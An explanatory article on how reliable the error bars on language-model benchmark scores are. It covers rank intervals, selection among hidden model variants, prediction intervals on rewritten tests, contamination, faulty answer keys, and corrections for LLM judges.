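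The count of six is about the broader question of which model would do better if the benchmark had covered other subjects. Many readers want to know that when they see one model ranked above another. But the benchmark's subjects, such as physics, law and psychology, are not a random sample from a larger population of subjects, so the clustered interval can only suggest how much the choice of subjects might matter. Kotawala therefore presents the result as a sensitivity analysis. For a ranking on MMLU-Pro itself, the ordinary paired interval seems the better default, with a warning added when a model's lead comes from a few subjects. Neither calculation accounts for smaller clusters within a subject, such as questions from the same exam.

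### How reliable are intervals for ranks?

A leaderboard of ten models contains 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still find about two differences on average. A rank interval gives the range of places a model might truly occupy, so it has to account for all of that model's comparisons at once.

The usual bootstrap redraws the items many times, ranks the models each time, and uses the middle 95% of each model's ranks as its interval. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) tested this method in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* on simulated leaderboards of 10 or 30 models. The intervals covered the true ranks 98.4% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66.1% of the time when some were.

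Ties make bootstrap intervals for ranks less reliable, partly because of how the true rank is defined. If five models are tied for the lead, Neuhof and Benjamini assign each of them the whole range from first to fifth, and an interval must contain all five places to count as correct. In any one test, the five finish in some order by luck. The bootstrap redraws from those same results, so the luckiest model stays near the top in most redraws and rarely comes last. Its interval might run only from first to third. With only two tied models, this rarely happens, because their order reverses in enough redraws for each interval to include both places, unless the observed gap is unusually large.

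Their corrected method builds each model's rank interval from paired tests of whether each other model is better or worse. The best possible rank is one plus the number of significantly better models, and the worst is the total number of models minus the number of significantly worse ones. Holm's correction limits false differences across the many tests. It compares the smallest p-value with the significance threshold divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with the threshold divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value is too large.

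These intervals covered the true ranks 98.4% of the time with ties and 99.9% without, so they are wider than a 95% interval needs to be. On real data they can be very wide. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on separate MMLU subjects, and on abstract algebra the intervals of nearly all the models overlapped almost completely. On high school macroeconomics, the intervals separated the models into a few groups. On Chatbot Arena data, the method gave the same intervals as the site's "rank spread" for about half of 45 models and wider ones for the rest.

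The guarantee applies to a model named in advance, not to whichever model turns out to be first, because picking the winner favors models with lucky errors. It also covers only the model's rank on a given task. To predict a model's rank on a new task, Neuhof and Benjamini combine its rank intervals from many tasks into a prediction interval. They built these intervals from 47 MMLU subjects and checked them on the other 10. Their settings guaranteed only 45% coverage, and every model's interval achieved at least that. A stronger guarantee would have needed wider intervals, and many models' intervals already spanned much of the ranking.

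### When a developer reports the best of several variants

Selection also makes the error bar on a single score less reliable when a developer publishes only the best of several variants. Meta reportedly tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. If all 27 were equally good and had independent errors, the error bar on the highest score would cover that variant's true score about 50% of the time.

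Independence is plausible on Chatbot Arena, where each variant collects its own votes. On an ordinary benchmark all variants answer the same items, so an easy set of items helps them all and gives the winner less of an edge. If the variants are equally good and have correlated, normally distributed errors, the winner's 95% interval has these coverages:

| Correlation between the variants' errors | Best of 10 variants | Best of 27 variants |
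|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 91% |

Coverage is better when the variants' true scores differ by much more than the measurement errors, because the highest measured score then usually belongs to the best variant.

Messing simulated how much a developer can raise a score by choosing among configurations when a judge model grades the answers. Trying ten configurations and reporting the best raised the score by an average of 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging over eight prompt wordings reduced this gain by only 12%, while using three judges instead of one reduced it by 30%, because 73% of the exploitable variation came from the choice of judge. Using five wordings and three judges together reduced it by 46%. The simulation did not measure coverage, and its numbers depend on the variation in one grading task.

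Using 27 variants instead of ten would increase the inflation by about 30%, not the roughly 40% that Messing states. The highest of ten independent normal errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, and the highest of 27 averages about 2.0.

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tested or how similar they were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore ask how many hidden variants it would take for selecting the best one to plausibly explain a published lead. They suppose that no variant is truly better than a chosen rival, and calculate how often the best of k variants would still lead by the published margin. The answer depends on the lowest correlation between any two variants, so they report a curve over possible correlations instead of one number.

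That correlation is easy to get wrong. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. Across all items pooled, the variants' results had a correlation of about 0.90. But the overall score gave both tests equal weight, and GSM8K has less than a tenth as many items as MMLU, so GSM8K accounted for 91% of the score's variance. The variants agreed much less on GSM8K, and the correlation between their overall scores was only 0.46. When Yang and Chen redrew whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation between overall scores rose to 0.92. The choice between fixed and sampled subjects therefore also affects how much selection distorts a score.

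They applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 394 comparisons between neighbors from different developers. In 391 of them, the lead was not significant in an ordinary one-sided 5% test, even before any allowance for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. These comparisons overlap and the leaderboard is crowded, so the share is weak evidence about larger gaps, but the order of most neighbors has no statistical support.

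Selection matters for the few leads that pass. The top model led its comparator by 2.61 SEs. If the lowest correlation between any two variants is 0.42 or 0.56, values that Yang and Chen use only as illustrations, that lead could survive 13 to 17 hidden variants, but not 27. It would survive 27 only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after also allowing for selection in the estimated correlation and SE. The third-ranked model's lead of 1.81 SEs is no longer supported with only three variants. A lead of 3.01 SEs on the second version of the leaderboard survived 27 under all the main assumptions.

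The figure of 27 comes from a different site, so none of this shows that the developers on that leaderboard tested hidden variants. A lead that passes shows only that at least one of the developer's variants beats the rival, and that variant may not be the published one. Developers can avoid this problem by using one set of items to choose a variant and another to score it, because the luck that helped it win does not carry over to new items.

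## Does the interval cover the score on a newly written test?

The most direct way to check an error bar is to score the model on newly written items. But even an interval that covers the true score 95% of the time will contain the score on a new test of the same length only about 83% of the time. An interval meant to contain the new score 95% of the time has to be wider.

Suppose the old test has n₁ items and the new one n₂. If item scores vary equally on both, the difference between the two test scores has a standard deviation of

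SE × √(1 + n₁/n₂),

where SE is the standard error on the old test. The old score plus or minus 1.96 times this quantity is a 95% prediction interval, which should contain the new score in 95 of 100 repetitions. For the model that solved 400 of 500 items, with a confidence interval from 76.5% to 83.5%, the result depends on the length of the new test:

| Items in the new test | 95% prediction interval | How often the old confidence interval contains the new score |
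|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71.4% to 88.6% | 58% |
| 500 | 75.0% to 85.0% | 83% |
| 2,000 | 76.1% to 83.9% | 92% |

In *Prediction Interval* (2016), the psychologists Spence and Stanley checked the method on 50,000 simulated pairs of studies, with 50 observations in each original study and 100 in each replication. The prediction interval contained the replication's mean 95.2% of the time, and the confidence interval contained it 89.7% of the time. They used a t quantile instead of 1.96.

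A prediction interval allows only for chance, so a new score outside it usually points to leaked items or a difference in difficulty.

### How a rebuilt test became harder by accident

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs by repeating the procedure used to build ImageNet, an image recognition test with 50,000 photographs. The model with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The prediction interval for its new score was about 82.1% to 83.7%, so chance cannot explain the drop. The other models' scores fell by similar amounts.

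Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new images were slightly harder, despite their efforts to match the difficulty. If the cause had been overfitting, after years of developers tuning their models on the same images, the newest models' scores should have fallen the most. Instead, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed.

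Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching. The ImageNet replication had matched new images to old ones by how many annotators agreed with each image's label. The new candidates came from the photo site Flickr, where unclear images were more common than in ImageNet. With about ten annotators per image, some unclear images got high agreement by luck and entered the new test. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 annotators, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. In the original measurements, agreement had been slightly higher for the new images.

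Correcting for this bias leaves 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained, which is too large to be explained by sampling error. But any team that selects new items to match a noisy measure of difficulty, such as the success rate of a few human testers, can make its test harder in the same way.

### New grade-school math problems

Language models may also have been trained on the test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, hired people to write GSM1k, 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K. They matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1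 old ones. The new test doesn't seem harder, although a trial this small could easily miss a modest difference.

Zhang and colleagues give a Z-score for each of 63 models, which is the difference between its GSM8K score and its score on the new problems, divided by the standard error of that difference. A Z-score beyond ±1.96 means, in effect, that the new score falls outside the prediction interval. This happened for 19 models, when chance alone would produce about three. Seventeen of them scored below the interval and two scored above it. The prediction interval contained 70% of the new scores instead of the expected 95%. The ordinary confidence interval around the GSM8K score contained about 56% of them, compared with an expected 82%.

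The 63 results are not independent, but harder problems on the new test cannot easily explain them, because many of the strongest models scored about the same on both tests. GPT-4o, for example, got 93.1% on the old test and 92.9% on the new one. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to lose more points, which suggests memorization.

The results also depend on the prompt format. With a second format, 13 models scored outside the range, and only five scored too low with both formats. One math model, deepseek-math-7b-rl, scored 3 points higher on the new problems with the first format and 6 points lower with the second.

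### Rewritten tests since 2025

The shortfalls on some recent tests are larger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares two coding agents' scores on 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark with their scores on versions of those tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. If the modified tasks were entirely new, the prediction intervals would extend no lower than 63.2% and 73.0%, so both scores fall below them, DeepSeek's only narrowly. The correct intervals are probably narrower, because each modified task shares much of its difficulty with the original.

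A modified task may also be harder for a model that has never seen the original. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) found that even clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased items from HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. To isolate memorization, they subtracted a clean model's drop from the drop of the model under study. The difference averaged 18.7 points for models deliberately trained on test items and −1.2 points for models trained only on the legitimate training data.

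Their method missed models that had trained on the paraphrases. Testing on newly generated items detected those models, with a gap of 33.4 points. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports no clean baseline for the modified coding tasks, so we can't tell how much of the 13- and 16-point drops comes from memory and how much from difficulty.

The text a model writes can provide stronger evidence. The same paper tested Kimi-K3.1-Pro on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. According to an automatic judge, the model stated rules from the hidden tests that were not in its instructions on nine of the tasks. Its predecessor did so on one. Another model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, kept writing after answering a test question and reproduced other questions from the same test. It wrote out 96% of the HumanEval problems with their reference solutions.

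Counting every reproduced item as wrong lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moves it from first to last among four models. Two of the others lose only 1.3 and 1.5 points. The leaks that the test detected could account for up to 16.6 points of ERNIE's score, but they probably account for less, because the model could have solved some of those items anyway.

In the extreme case, memorization can produce almost the entire score. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports the results of training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on public test sets. The model scored over 99% on NarrativeQA, a reading test, when its training included that test, and 13.5% in a run that apparently left it out.

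A higher score on familiar questions is weaker evidence that memorization inflates scores. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models scored 7.4 points higher on medical questions they could reconstruct from memory than on others. But this may be partly because widely published questions cover better-known medicine. The questions that only the larger of two related models got right were harder to reconstruct than average, so memorization does not seem to explain the larger models' lead.

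Models don't always score higher on public items. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public items and 112 unpublished ones. The 28 models tested averaged 68.3% on the public items and 72.0% on the unpublished ones. For a single model, sampling error alone could produce a difference of about 18 points between sets of these sizes. The paper reports a much narrower interval for the average difference, 1.5 to 6.3 points, because it resamples the models and keeps the items fixed. The interval is therefore of little use for predicting how another 30 public items would compare.

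Contamination may affect rankings less than scores. Among 47 public models from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, Xiao and Cheng found a correlation of 0.997 between the rankings on original and paraphrased items, and no model moved more than three places. If every model gains the same few points, every error bar is a few points too high, even though the order stays correct. The order can still change when one model has memorized far more than the others, as ERNIE shows.

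### Why bias hurts large tests most

A sampling interval measures how much a score would vary around its own average. If contamination raises that average by 3 points, the interval moves up with it. For an unbiased error bar with standard error σ, a bias of b changes the coverage to

Φ(1.96 − b/σ) − Φ(−1.96 − b/σ).

These are the results for a bias of 3 points and a score near 80%:

| Items | SE (points) | Actual coverage of a 95% bar |
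|---|---|---|
| 178 | 3 | 83% |
| 400 | 2 | 68% |
| 1,600 | 1 | 15% |
| 6,400 | 0.5 | less than 0.01% |

Adding items shortens the error bar but doesn't move it closer to the true score. Evaluators rarely know an upper limit on the bias, but those who do could keep coverage at 95% or more by extending the bar by that amount on each side.

Wrong answer keys also cause bias, usually downward. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key for four-option questions are wrong, and a model's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. A model that answers 95% of the questions correctly then scores about 90.3%, while one that answers half correctly scores about 48.3%. The stronger model loses 4.7 points and the weaker one 1.7, so key errors also shrink the gap between them.

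A second test written in the same way would probably have similar errors in its answer key, and so the same bias. A new test reveals those errors only if its writers check their answers more carefully. For GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues discarded 689 of 2,108 draft problems because a second person reached a different answer, though some of those were probably the second person's mistakes. They also note likely errors in GSM8K. If GSM1k has fewer wrong answers in its key, that would raise scores on it and could hide part of the drop that occurs when models can't rely on memorized GSM8K problems.

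### When another model does the grading

Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Its reliability depends on its sensitivity, the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. For a model with true accuracy θ, the expected score is

θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity as their main example. By this formula, the judge gives a model with a true accuracy of 50% a score of 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% a score of 84%. The score matches the true accuracy only at 75%. In simulations with 1,000 items, the ordinary interval almost never contained the true accuracy unless that accuracy was near 75%.

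Adding judges averages out mistakes that are peculiar to one judge, but judges share many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people, and Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the most common human label. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the formula for clustered items gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes, with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. Even an unlimited number of such judges would provide only about 2.6.

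All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When the judges all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. On a second data set, the panel did 6.5 points worse than its best member. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges.

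Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous items, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. The judges also shared a bias toward "contradiction", which averaging their verdicts does not remove. When all nine were wrong, about half of their wrong verdicts were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of all items had that label.

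### Correcting a judge with human labels

A small sample of human labels can reveal the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues estimate sensitivity and specificity from such a sample and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

corrected score = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the example judge, a raw score of 60% becomes (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 50%, the true value. The interval must also allow for error in the two estimated rates. In simulations with 200 human labels, its coverage was close to 95% at every true accuracy from 0% to 100%. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, coverage was 95% to 99% for six models. Each of those figures comes from 100 random splits of the data, so its standard error is about 2 points.

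The corrected intervals are wide. At a true accuracy of 50%, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, the formula gives about ±10 points. Averaging the 200 human labels alone would give ±7 points. At that accuracy, even with unlimited judged answers, the judge has to be right about 85% of the time on both correct and wrong answers before the correction is worth using. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined on Chatbot Arena was good enough to beat human labels alone.

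Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average score on the full test and adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on the labeled sample. A refined version, PPI++, relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor. The labeled sample must resemble the test. Suppose the example judge grades a test on which the model is right half the time, but the labeled answers are right 75% of the time. The judge's errors cancel in the labeled sample, so the average difference is zero and prediction-powered inference reports 60% instead of 50%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 50% if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

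A judge's error rates can differ between the models being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, simulated comparisons in which the judge graded one model more accurately than the other. PPI++ with separate labels for each model kept coverage close to 95%. The Rogan–Gladen correction fell short of that when it used one set of error rates for both models.

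Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, where the answer key shows that Gemma is 4.8 points better. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these results:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
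| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |
| PPI++ with twice as many labels | 14.2 | 9.0 to 19.5 |

The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and its sensitivity plus specificity minus one was only 0.09. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by this number, so small errors in the estimated rates become very large errors in the corrected score. The PPI++ estimates favored the better model but overstated its lead. Both PPI++ intervals from this judge missed the true difference, as did one of the two from a second judge. All four intervals compare the same two models on the same subject, so the three misses are not independent. On the math questions, where the models were almost tied, all four PPI++ intervals contained the true difference.

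Each of these corrections treats the human labels as the truth. If the annotators make mistakes, the evaluator measures how often the judge agrees with them, not how often it is right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to remove this second bias when the annotators' error rates are known. The method assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes, both among right answers and among wrong ones. Fluent but false answers that fool both would violate that assumption.
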